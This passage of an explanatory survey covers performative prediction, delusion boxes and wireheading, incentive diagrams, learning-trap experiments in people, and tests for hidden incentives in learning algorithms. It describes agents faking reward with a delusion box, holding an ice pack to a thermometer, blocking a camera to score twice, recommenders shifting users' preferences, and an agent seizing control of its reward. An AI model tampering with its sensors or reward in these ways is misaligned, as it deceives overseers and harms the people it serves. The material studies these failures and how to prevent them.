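Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. After one round of retraining, the distance between any two models is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. The theorem assumes that the learner sees everybody's outcomes after each deployment. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when the learner sees outcomes only for the people it accepted.

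Retraining can converge to a poor model. Set m = 0 and e = 0.6, so the trait matters only because people follow the prediction. Retraining multiplies t by 0.6 each round and ends at t = 0, where the model gives everyone a probability of 0.5. This prediction is correct, but its loss of 0.25 is the highest for any t. A model with t = 0.5 would predict yes with certainty when x = +1, and its loss would be only 0.20, although the true probability would be 0.8. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows the same result in a similar family of problems, where methods that look for stable models converge to the worst model when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β.

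Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, concludes more broadly that a forecaster can always efficiently find calibrated predictions, however outcomes respond to them. If predictions are calibrated, then, for instance, 70% of the people who receive a forecast of 70% go on to say yes. But a forecast can pass every such test and still explain none of the differences between people, as with the forecast of 0.5 for everyone. Perdomo's result answers Morgenstern's worry, and it suggests that people who worried about self-defeating forecasts were asking for too little.

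In some problems no single model is stable. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They prove that if an algorithm's total regret after T rounds, measured against the best single model in hindsight, is Regret(T), then a random choice among its T models is stable to within Regret(T)/T. The proof makes no assumption about how the population responds. If the learner in the example starts at 0 and then forecasts the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one, its forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. They approach 1/2, while the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and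 1.

Farina and Perdomo's result also avoids a computational barrier. When people respond strongly to predictions, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, which is standard evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. But a stable mixture of models, like a single stable model, can be far from optimal.

As with the stuck seller, finding an optimal model requires exploration, because data collected under a stable model never contradict it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The learner has more information than the seller had, because after deploying one model it can compute the loss that any other model would have had on the same data. It can't see how far the data would move if it deployed the other model, but a known limit on sensitivity bounds that movement. It can therefore rule out some bad models without trying them.

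### When steering is welcome

Schools predict which pupils are likely to drop out so that they can help them. If the help works, the prediction turns out false, and *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a paradoxical aim in such cases. Nobody would want the school to withhold help to keep its predictions accurate. The predictions are meant to change outcomes, and the objection is to changing outcomes merely to improve the forecaster's score.

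*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) examines how minimising performative risk affects the people involved. One case is a medical forecast with a placebo effect, where expecting to recover makes recovery more likely. Suppose a drug helps 62.5% of patients when the forecast is 62.5%. If patients respond to the forecast as strongly as in the coin example, forecasting 66.7% gives the lowest expected loss and raises recoveries to 63.3%. Patients might be happy with that, but for a drug that helps 37.5%, the best forecast is 33.3%, which lowers recoveries to 36.7%. This happens because expected squared loss is lower when the outcome is more certain, whether that outcome is recovery or failure.

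A designer can instead choose a loss that encourages good outcomes as well as accurate predictions, as *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* notes. In the extreme case, the loss is just the number of patients who fail to recover. A forecaster minimising it would predict recovery for everyone, and its forecasts would then not help a doctor identify which patients need a different drug. So the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and can't derive that choice mathematically.

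Whether a forecaster has a reason to steer events also depends on when its forecast is scored. Tsoy and colleagues distinguish slow deployment, where people adapt to a forecast before it is scored, from rapid deployment, where they adapt only afterwards. Slow deployment gives even a forecaster that maximizes a single period's score a reason to steer, while rapid deployment gives one only to a forecaster that also counts later scores. Suppose that, under rapid deployment, an event has a 0.70 chance today, and tomorrow's chance will be halfway between 0.70 and whatever the forecaster announces today. A forecaster that maximizes only today's score announces 0.70. If it also counts tomorrow's score, at nine tenths of the weight, it does best to announce 0.82. That makes today's error larger but raises tomorrow's chance to 0.76, which it then announces honestly.

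Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of how much a forecasting firm can steer its users. The measure, called performative power, is the largest average change in users' data that the firm could cause by any action available to it. A firm with no performative power can only fit its forecasts to the world as it is, like a seller too small to affect the market price. In a simple model where users respond rationally, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none because users can leave. Real platforms are seldom perfect substitutes, so competition would probably weaken the incentive to steer users without removing it.

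*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an app's maker can draw conclusions about future users from current ones when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, current users fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them, so the maker's data looks best when the model is most wrong about that population. The paper finds that the more the predictions change the world, the harder it is to learn from it, although retraining on the distorted sample can sometimes improve the guarantees on how well the conclusions generalize.

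### The delusion box

A forecaster that steers still has to change what people do. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that doesn't have to. They place a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world, and every observation passes through a program in the box that the agent writes. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything.

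Ring and Orseau ask how four agents would use the box. All four are variants of AIXI, the idealised agent from the previous section, and differ only in what they maximise. Ring and Orseau's conclusions rest more on argument than on formal theorems.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can order the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't know beforehand that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to that, and r its average reward if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P, because the agent gets full reward if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

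P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 a step, a probability P of 2/3 is enough for the agent to tamper. If it earns 0.9, the agent might not tamper until P passes 0.91. Earning more from honest work delays the tampering, but for any reward r below 1 a step, some level of confidence is enough to cause it.

The goal-seeking agent wants to reach a goal once, and each extra step halves the value of reaching it. Whether it has reached the goal depends only on its observations, so it can fake success by using the box to produce the right ones. If faking the goal takes two steps and achieving it takes ten, faking is the better choice when the agent assigns a probability of only slightly more than 1/256 to the box.

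The prediction-seeking agent earns a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It would make many errors predicting the real world because the world is complicated, but none if it used a box that replaced its observations with zeros. The agent also needs less evidence to learn that it has the box than to learn how the world works, so it can stop observing the world long before understanding it. A forecaster that steers people towards behaviour that is easier to predict has a weaker form of the same motive.

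The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself, so using the box constantly would defeat its purpose, though it may still use it occasionally. It is the only one of the four agents that keeps observing the world, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their case is incomplete, since an agent that wants only knowledge has no reason to do anything useful for people. It might also be especially inclined to disturb whatever it understands least.

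The reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace the observations they would need to detect danger. This difference matters when Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent has full reward for as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. The prediction-seeking agent also has reason to survive, but it must observe the world to detect threats, and doing so causes prediction errors.

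### Judging by the world instead of the reading

All three agents that use the box value something in their observations. An agent could instead value the state of the world, as estimated by its model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this as the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal.

For example, a program might look after a refrigerator full of vaccines that has just started to warm up. It can run a repair routine that works with probability 0.8, or it can hold an ice pack against the thermometer, which guarantees a safe reading but leaves the vaccines warm. The table shows the expected score of each action under three scoring rules.

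| What earns a score of 1 | Repair | Ice pack |
|---|---|---|
| A safe reading | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Cold vaccines, by the program's present model | 0.80 | 0 |
| Its later confidence that the vaccines are cold, if it will forget the ice pack | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The last row assumes that the program will be 99% sure after a safe reading and certain of failure after an unsafe one, so repair scores 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. An agent that maximises its later confidence has the same motive to tamper as one that maximises readings. The remedy works only if the agent judges the future by its current model, which includes the fact that an ice pack doesn't cool vaccines.

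An agent that judges by its present model also has a reason to protect the thermometer. Suppose that after attempting the repair, it can move the vaccines to another refrigerator, which saves them with probability 0.9. If the thermometer works, the agent moves them only when the repair has failed, and saves them with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If it can't tell whether the repair worked, its best choice is to move them anyway, which saves them with probability 0.9. A working thermometer therefore raises the probability of saving the vaccines by 0.08.

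The obvious weakness is that the agent's model may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and worse problems than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair, but a model can predict perfectly and still leave open which part of it the score refers to. If the program learned its aim from examples in which the thermometer was always accurate, "the vaccines are cold" and "the thermometer reads cold" fit the examples equally well. Let q be the probability the program gives to the second interpretation. Then the ice pack is worth q and repair is worth 0.8, so a program with q above 0.8 would tamper even if its model of the refrigerator were perfect.

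### Finding incentives in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues show how to look for these motives before building anything. Their causal influence diagrams have one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its score, and others for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one quantity directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent sees that quantity before choosing. Three of their criteria for diagrams with a single decision matter here:

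- **Value of information.** Add an arrow from the variable to the decision. The agent could gain from seeing the variable if it would still carry news about the score, given the agent's choice and everything else it sees. This applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect.
- **Value of control.** The agent could gain from setting the variable, if it had the power to, when arrows lead from the variable to the score. Arrows from observations that are useless to the agent don't count.
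- **Instrumental control incentive.** The agent could gain from influencing the variable by means of its decision when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the last criterion is needed. Earlier definitions overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour because they counted events that the agent would benefit from but can't bring about. For example, the refrigerator program would benefit from cooler weather, but it can't change the weather.

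In the refrigerator's diagram, the weather and the program's decision both affect the temperature. The temperature affects the later reading, and so does the decision, because of the ice pack. Everitt and colleagues' own example is a recommender that chooses posts for a user. The user's original preferences affect what they click, but the posts may change those preferences and, through them, the clicks.

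| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later reading, if the reading is the score | Too late to see | Yes | Yes |
| Later reading, if the temperature is the score | Too late to see | No | No |
| User's original preferences, if clicks are the score | Yes | Yes | No |
| User's changed preferences, if clicks are the score | Too late to see | Yes | Yes |

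The answer is "yes" if the incentive exists for at least one choice of numbers that fits the diagram, and "no" otherwise. Everitt and colleagues point out that the criteria can't compare the strength of two incentives. When the reading is the score, the diagram shows that the program can gain by cooling either the refrigerator or the thermometer, but which one it chooses depends on the values 0.8 and 1.

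The criteria also don't distinguish improving a sensor from corrupting it. Once the program will use the reading to decide whether to move the vaccines, a new chain runs from its first decision through the reading and the later decision to the vaccines. If the temperature is the score, the criteria's answer for the reading then changes from "no" to "yes". But the program has a reason to keep the thermometer accurate, since an accurate reading is worth 0.08 to it. Someone using the diagram to find dangerous incentives would have to work out separately whether the program has a reason to improve the sensor or corrupt it.

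### Remedies and what they leave open

Everitt and colleagues propose a different score for the recommender. A separate model predicts whether the user, with their original preferences, would click on each post, and the score is the number of predicted clicks. Changing the user's preferences no longer affects the score, so the instrumental control incentive disappears, but the recommender still has a reason to offer posts the user would like. The prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts. One way to do this is to train the model on the clicks each post gets when a user sees it alone.

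Suppose a calm post gets a click 40% of the time, now and later. An angry post gets one only 35% of the time at first, but leaves the user in a mood to click on the next post 60% of the time. Over two posts, a recommender that maximises real clicks would start with the angry one. The new score removes that incentive. But if the user's original chance of clicking on the angry post were 45%, a recommender using the new score would choose it as the more attractive post, and the user's mood would change just as much. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that their criterion ignores such side effects.

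The incentive can also return through an arrow that the designer left out of the diagram. If the company later retrains the prediction model on current users, the posts shown today affect those users' preferences, which affect the new model and therefore later scores. A recommender that plans that far ahead would again gain by changing preferences. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams represent changing causal relationships poorly.

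Shortening the agent's horizon cuts off such long routes. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* applies this idea to an agent called BoMAI to address the danger that a reward-seeking agent will seize control of its reward. BoMAI works with a human operator in a sealed room and cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends if the operator leaves. Events outside the room can't affect that reward, so the agent has no reason to seek power over them. It could still gain by misleading the operator inside the room. The algorithm also needs far too much computation for any computer to run, and the paper offers it as a source of design features for practical systems. Tsoy and colleagues' slow deployment shows another limit of short horizons, because the score for a single period there already includes people's response.

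Everitt and Hutter (2018) list delusion boxes among several sources of misalignment, such as badly specified rewards, and describe a way to remove each. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests check whether a learning algorithm finds an incentive that its designer missed.

Removing an incentive to steer doesn't keep the world as it was, and it can make the disturbance larger. In Tsoy and colleagues' model, let a route have a 62.5% chance of being clear if nobody publishes a forecast, and let drivers crowd onto it when the forecast is good. With a response of moderate strength (their α is −0.2), four possible forecasts have these results:

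| Forecast | Announced chance that the route is clear | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last observed chance | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Comes true | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Has the lowest expected squared loss | 57.1% | 58.6% |
| Leaves traffic undisturbed | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The forecaster that ignores its own influence has no motive to steer traffic, but it disturbs traffic most. The one that minimises performative risk slightly understates the chance that the route will be clear, because a more optimistic forecast would bring that chance closer to even and make the outcome harder to predict. This understatement also happens to reduce crowding. A forecaster could leave traffic undisturbed only by announcing that the route will probably be blocked when it will probably be clear.

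## Experiments with people who see only what they choose

A diner who has a bad first meal at a good restaurant may never go back and learn that the meal was unusual, while one who has a good first meal at a bad restaurant will probably return and discover the mistake. People stop trying what first went badly, so their underestimates last while their overestimates get corrected. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. The seller stuck at a price of 1 was a theoretical case of incomplete learning, and experiments can test whether people get stuck too.

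### The arithmetic of a bad start

The bias appears even if a bad start only makes people collect less evidence. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives the example of a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more. Otherwise, the learner draws one more. The learner's final estimate is the average of all the draws.

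The first two payoffs average 0.564 in expectation after a good start and −0.564 after a bad one. Later draws average zero, the true value, so more of them bring the expected estimate closer to the truth. Ten more draws follow a good start, so the first two payoffs make up 2 of 12 draws, and the expected final estimate is 0.564 × 2/12 = 0.094. Only one more draw follows a bad start, so the first two make up 2 of 3, and the expected final estimate is −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376. The two starts are equally likely, so the overall expectation is −0.141.

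More generally, suppose the learner makes k first draws, then h more if their average is positive and l more if it isn't. For payoffs with mean 0 and standard deviation σ,

expected estimate = −σ√k (h − l) ÷ [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

The bias grows in proportion to σ and becomes positive if the learner draws more after a bad start. Denrell also finds that 58.7% of learners in the example end below zero. About 37% of those who start above zero later fall below it, but only about 20% of those who start below zero later rise above it.

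Bayesian learners would give less weight to a small sample. Denrell proves that the average of their final beliefs equals the prior mean, so they have no bias on average. With normal distributions, however, most of them still end up with beliefs below the prior mean if they sample more after good news.

A smaller example shows how both can be true. An option is equally likely to be good, succeeding 75% of the time, or bad, succeeding 25% of the time. Each learner tries it once, stops after a failure, and tries it twice more after a success. If learners update by Bayes' rule, 59% of them end up giving the option a 25% chance of being good. Another 19% give it a 75% chance and 22% give it a 96% chance, so the average is still 50%. Although every learner reasons correctly and only half the options are bad, most learners end up thinking theirs is probably bad.

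### Learning which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, looked for this asymmetry with a computer game. They showed 88 students each of 36 kinds of bean three times. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a bean added or removed 10 units of energy, and each turn used up 1 unit. A student who declined a bean learned nothing about it. Afterwards, the students sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones.

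To test whether people simply remember bad outcomes better, Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students and told some of them what each bean would have done even when they rejected it. These students learned good and bad beans equally well, while the gap remained large among those who saw only the results of their choices. This suggests that better memory for bad outcomes did not cause the gap, since it should have affected both groups. Both groups also tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad, so missing feedback did not explain all of the students' pessimism.

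Another of their experiments, with 137 students, varied the incentive to try a bean. For one group, good beans gave 10 points and bad ones took away 2. For the other, good beans gave 2 and bad ones took away 10. The first group accepted 73% of beans and the second 63%, and the gap in learning was smaller in the first group. This fits the theory, because the students who stood to lose less by exploring explored more and formed more accurate beliefs about the good beans. But a gain of 10 may also be easier to remember than a gain of 2. In a separate experiment with equal payoffs, 130 students solved mazes before and between rounds of the game. Those who guided an animal to food, and whose instructions described the game in terms of gains, accepted 69% of beans. Those who helped an animal escape a predator, and whose instructions described losses, accepted 56%. The gap in learning was again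 smaller in the group that accepted more.

### When a wrong rule hides the evidence against it

One bad experience can also lead people to avoid a whole category. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, asked 101 online participants to play beekeepers, who could harvest honey from a hive or avoid it. The bees differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern, and were dangerous only if they had a particular pair of features, such as spots and antennae. Harvesting earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and lost 10 if they were dangerous.

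Someone who avoids all spotted bees, believing them dangerous, never gets stung but also never discovers that spotted bees without antennae are friendly. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call this a learning trap, a false belief that stays stable even with extensive experience. The trap is easy to overlook because the person sees only successes, even though they earn 16 cents over one round of the 16 bee varieties and someone using the correct rule earns 24.

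In the 2015 experiment, participants who saw only the results of their harvests later chose correctly on 71.5% of test trials, compared with 81.5% for those who also learned what the avoided hives would have given. The first group's choices fitted a one-feature rule more closely. On average, its members estimated that 36% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28% for the fully informed group. The actual share was 25%. The fully informed group did not earn significantly more, partly because a few of its members harvested from nearly every hive.

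*How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 45% of participants in the 2018 experiments settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% found the correct one. In the paper's own replication, a similar share settled on a one-feature rule.

In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) varied both the feedback and the order of the first 24 bees. In the misleading order, a one-feature rule fitted every bee for the first 18 trials. The friendly bees that contradicted the rule came only afterwards, when many participants might already be avoiding them. In the helpful order, participants met every kind of friendly bee before any dangerous one. Each of the six groups had 75 to 80 people, and each person made 96 choices before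 the test. The table gives the share of participants who used a one-feature rule in the test.

| Order of the first bees | Feedback on every bee | Feedback on chosen bees only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 21.3% |
| Misleading | 8.0% | 42.7% |
| Helpful | 3.7% | 28.9% |

Misleading early evidence did little harm to people who continued to get feedback on every bee. Among those who got feedback only on the bees they chose, it doubled the share who became trapped. The helpful order protected people no better than a random one. Among people who saw only the results of their choices, those who mostly used a one-feature rule averaged 98 points, those who used the correct rule averaged 123, and those who followed neither averaged 85. A simple, partly wrong rule can therefore be better than no clear rule, which may be one reason people settle for it.

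### Getting out of a trap

Trapped participants seem to gain little from more practice on their own. In one experiment by Budiono and colleagues, 19 trapped participants continued alone for another 64 trials, and none found the correct rule. Another 25 watched the choices of a supposed partner, actually a computer program that used the correct rule. About a third of them escaped, even though they couldn't see what the partner earned.

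Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, found much the same with 174 adults, 32% of whom fell into the trap. Nearly 40% of the trapped participants who watched someone use the correct rule later adopted it. Of those who watched someone use the same mistaken rule as their own, 93% kept it. Participants who already knew the correct rule did not abandon it after watching someone use a worse one.

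A partner with a different mistaken rule harvests from some of the hives that the trapped person wrongly avoids, so its choices contain useful evidence. Hayes and colleagues found that watching such a partner helped people escape, but Budiono and colleagues found no significant improvement. A later paper, *How does social learning affect trapped learners?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), suggests that people have trouble working out their partner's rule. Those who correctly inferred a partner's optimal rule almost always adopted it.

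Exploring more at the start may prevent the problem. Hayes and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik in which four- and five-year-olds tried more options than adults and fell into traps less often.

### How much the effect explains

The hot stove effect is harder to demonstrate with a single risky option. Rich and Gureckis note that it has been surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory. One complication is that people also rely on small samples of their experience, which often contain no rare outcomes, and this can counteract the hot stove effect or add to it.

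Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tried to separate the two. In each of three problems, 42 students in Kyoto chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. The table shows how often they chose the option with the higher average payoff, alongside results from earlier experiments by Greg Barron and Ido Erev.

| Better option | Alternative | Barron and Erev | Fujikawa |
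|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points with probability 0.8 | 3 points for certain | 63% | 48% |
| 4 points with probability 0.2 | 3 points with probability 0.25 | 51% | 55% |
| 32 points with probability 0.1 | 3 points for certain | 28% | 22% |

The top row matters most because two tendencies conflict there. Reliance on small samples should lead people to choose the risky button, which usually pays 4, while dislike of an occasional zero should lead them to avoid it. Barron and Erev's result suggested that reliance on small samples was the stronger tendency, but Fujikawa found the two about equally strong. In the bottom row, both tendencies favour the certain 3 points, and people chose the better option least often there.

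This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Fujikawa had no group that saw the payoffs of both buttons, so the conclusion depends on comparing students in Kyoto with another laboratory's subjects. The students also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. In the first problem, seven of the 42 students pressed the better button at most seven times in 400. Two of those seven never pressed it, so a bad result from that button can't have put them off.

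More recent work suggests that whether a false impression lasts depends on the setting. *The road not taken* (2026) gave people two identical options but arranged the early evidence to favour one. The false impression lasted when a good outcome meant escaping something unpleasant, but not when it meant winning money. Because the options were identical, however, participants lost little by keeping their preference. *How first impressions can trap us into making suboptimal decisions* (Dolan, 2024) reports on another study, in which people kept choosing an option they had preferred early on even though a better one was available.

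### What these tasks reveal about incentives

Nobody in these experiments gained by limiting the information they received. The trapped beekeepers wanted to avoid stings and lost information as a side effect, which reduced their earnings. The differences between people with full and limited feedback are therefore not evidence that anyone wanted to know less.

The experiments do provide evidence about the opposite incentive, which is to explore. Rich and Gureckis in effect ran the comparison suggested by the two-period choice at the start. In the first 16 trials, people who had to try a hive to learn about it harvested more often than people who would learn about it either way, apparently because they were willing to risk a sting for the information.

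They may still have stopped too early. Halfway through the task, a trapped participant will meet the wrongly avoided kind of bee about eight more times. Let p be the participant's probability that this kind is friendly. Testing one, and harvesting from the rest if it turns out friendly, has an expected value in cents of

16p − 10(1 − p)

This is positive if p exceeds 5/13, or about 38%. A myopic participant would need p to exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

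But a participant can do this calculation only after recognising spotted bees without antennae as a separate kind. Only 23% of the people with limited feedback could name the right pair of features afterwards. Participants may have undervalued information or not noticed where the useful information was, and their choices look the same either way.

Experiments with small payments and cartoon bees also can't show how much people would explore when more is at stake. A natural experiment provides a little evidence. A strike on the London Underground forced commuters to try other routes, and in 2017 Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems showed that this led some of them to change their route permanently. Those commuters had apparently been exploring too little, even though they made the same journey day after day.

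### People who decline free information

In other experiments, researchers offer people information directly and record who refuses it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published one in 2007 in which students chose how to divide money with an anonymous recipient. One option gave the student $6 and the recipient $1, and the other gave them $5 each. When students could see all the payoffs, 74% chose the equal split.

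Other students saw only their own payoffs. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, and if they were reversed, the $6 option was better for both people. Students could click a button to find out for free, but 44% did not. Among students for whom the payoffs were not reversed, only 38% chose the equal split.

A student who cares only about money has no use for the information, and one who cares only about the final payoffs to both people should want it. Refusing it makes more sense if the student would feel guilty knowing about the harm, or expects that knowing would create pressure to give up a dollar. Good's theorem doesn't cover such a choice because, as with the crime novel, the value of the choice depends on what the student knows.

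The refusals may also partly reflect inertia. Zachary Grossman tested this in 2014 by changing what happened if people did nothing. When people had to click to become informed, 45% stayed ignorant. That fell to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Some people wanted not to know, but far fewer than the original design suggested. Others may have valued ignorance only as long as they didn't have to choose it openly.

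In 2017, Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff provided stronger evidence that some people prefer not to know. Participants in their experiment had to pay to avoid a test for a herpes virus, so inertia would have led them to take it. They were about three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared of two types of the virus, which suggests that they were paying to avoid the distress of a bad result. That is a coherent reason to refuse, but they may also have given up useful information, since a positive result could have helped them seek treatment or protect a partner.

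## Experiments with algorithms that learn from data they influence

Researchers who study a learning algorithm write its score and learning rule themselves, so they can change one while keeping the other fixed. This makes it easier to tell whether the algorithm shifts its own data because the shift raises its score or as a by-product of how it learns. When studying people, researchers have to infer why someone sought or avoided information.

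Krueger and colleagues devised the first tests for this purpose. Each test lets a learner make a small sacrifice now in return for an easier task on the next step. A learner passes if it declines this trade, as a myopic learner should.

### A prediction test and a game against oneself

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and tries to minimise its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to zero for one round if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for y₂ in the previous round. This is performative prediction with a one-round delay. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on y₂ from 1 to about 1.25 and lowers the expected squared error on y₁ in the next round by σ², so it reduces the total error over two rounds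 if σ² exceeds 0.25.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by 1/2, whatever it did before, but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperating is the better policy if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should defect.

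Plain myopic learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which engineers use to tune learning algorithms. It runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The learners were still myopic and were scored the same way as before, but many failed when populations were large and the intervals between copying were short.

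### Why the outer loop makes myopic learners cooperate

An outer loop can compare results over a longer period than the learners inside it do. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the last T steps. The learner cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with T = 1, when it looked only at the latest reward. A learner that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. Krueger and colleagues give an example in which one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop replaces one of them with a copy of it. On the next step the new defector earns 1/2, but the original one, which also defected on the previous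 step, earns −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the cooperators still earn 0. The outer loop then starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators, and within a few steps all five cooperate again.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer helps a learner survive. With context swapping, the results of both tests returned to nearly those of plain learners, although with ten learners and T = 1 the swapped learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

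In these tests, no single learner gave any weight to the future. The training process as a whole still followed the incentive, because its outer loop kept the learners with better scores, and those were the ones that had improved their own surroundings.

### A myopic learner that cooperates without an outer loop

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With γ = 0, each estimate in the second test is the action's average reward so far. Krueger and colleagues had the agent act at random 10% of the time. In three of the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

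If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would soon learn to defect. But an agent that usually takes the action with the higher estimate tends to repeat its previous move. Most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while most moves in a run of defections follow defection and earn −1/2. The average for the present move therefore includes a benefit that the previous move caused.

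When the agent occasionally defects during a cooperative stretch, it earns 1/2 and its estimate for defecting rises. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 for each defection after the first, and then returns to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both estimates stayed close to −0.07.

This failure was less robust than the one with the outer loop. It appeared in only 10 of 30 runs, and only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad defection. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. The cooperation also looks more like a by-product than a response to an incentive, since the algorithm never compares long-run results and cooperates only because correlated data distort its estimates. Context swapping removed the correlation, and every run then passed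 the test.

### A recommender that changes its users

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Users become more likely to return if the top article interests them, and seeing an article always increases their interest in similar ones. The network is scored on how well it predicts clicks.

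The mix of users shifted even with plain training, usually until only one type of user remained. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, both the mix of users and their interests shifted faster, and interests shifted more in total. Faster learning alone might speed up these shifts, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than plain training below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly accurate learners could exploit the incentive.

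The basic drift is therefore a by-product of the simulation's rules, and the extra drift at high accuracy is evidence that the learners pursued an incentive. This evidence is weaker than in the two tests, because a shift in users can raise accuracy, so learners with equal accuracy may not be equally good at prediction. Context swapping didn't reduce the drift here. The copies of the service develop different audiences, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in the next, and without the outer loop, swapping mainly made learning harder.

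Follow-up work has been sparse. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the paper's authors, later proposed giving the prisoner's dilemma to language models but reported no results. The test was designed for learning algorithms, so it is unclear how to give the test's goal to an already trained model. If a prompt explains the goal and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating cooperative people in its training text. Training the model further on the game with γ = 0 would give a clearer result, unless the model recognised the test because the paper was in its training data.

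Related work supports the use of short horizons against sensor tampering. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examines a small grid world where blocking a camera lets an agent score twice. Heath confirms from released data that ordinary reinforcement learning led to a tampering rate of 91.5%, while short-horizon training with a far-sighted overseer's approval led to no tampering.

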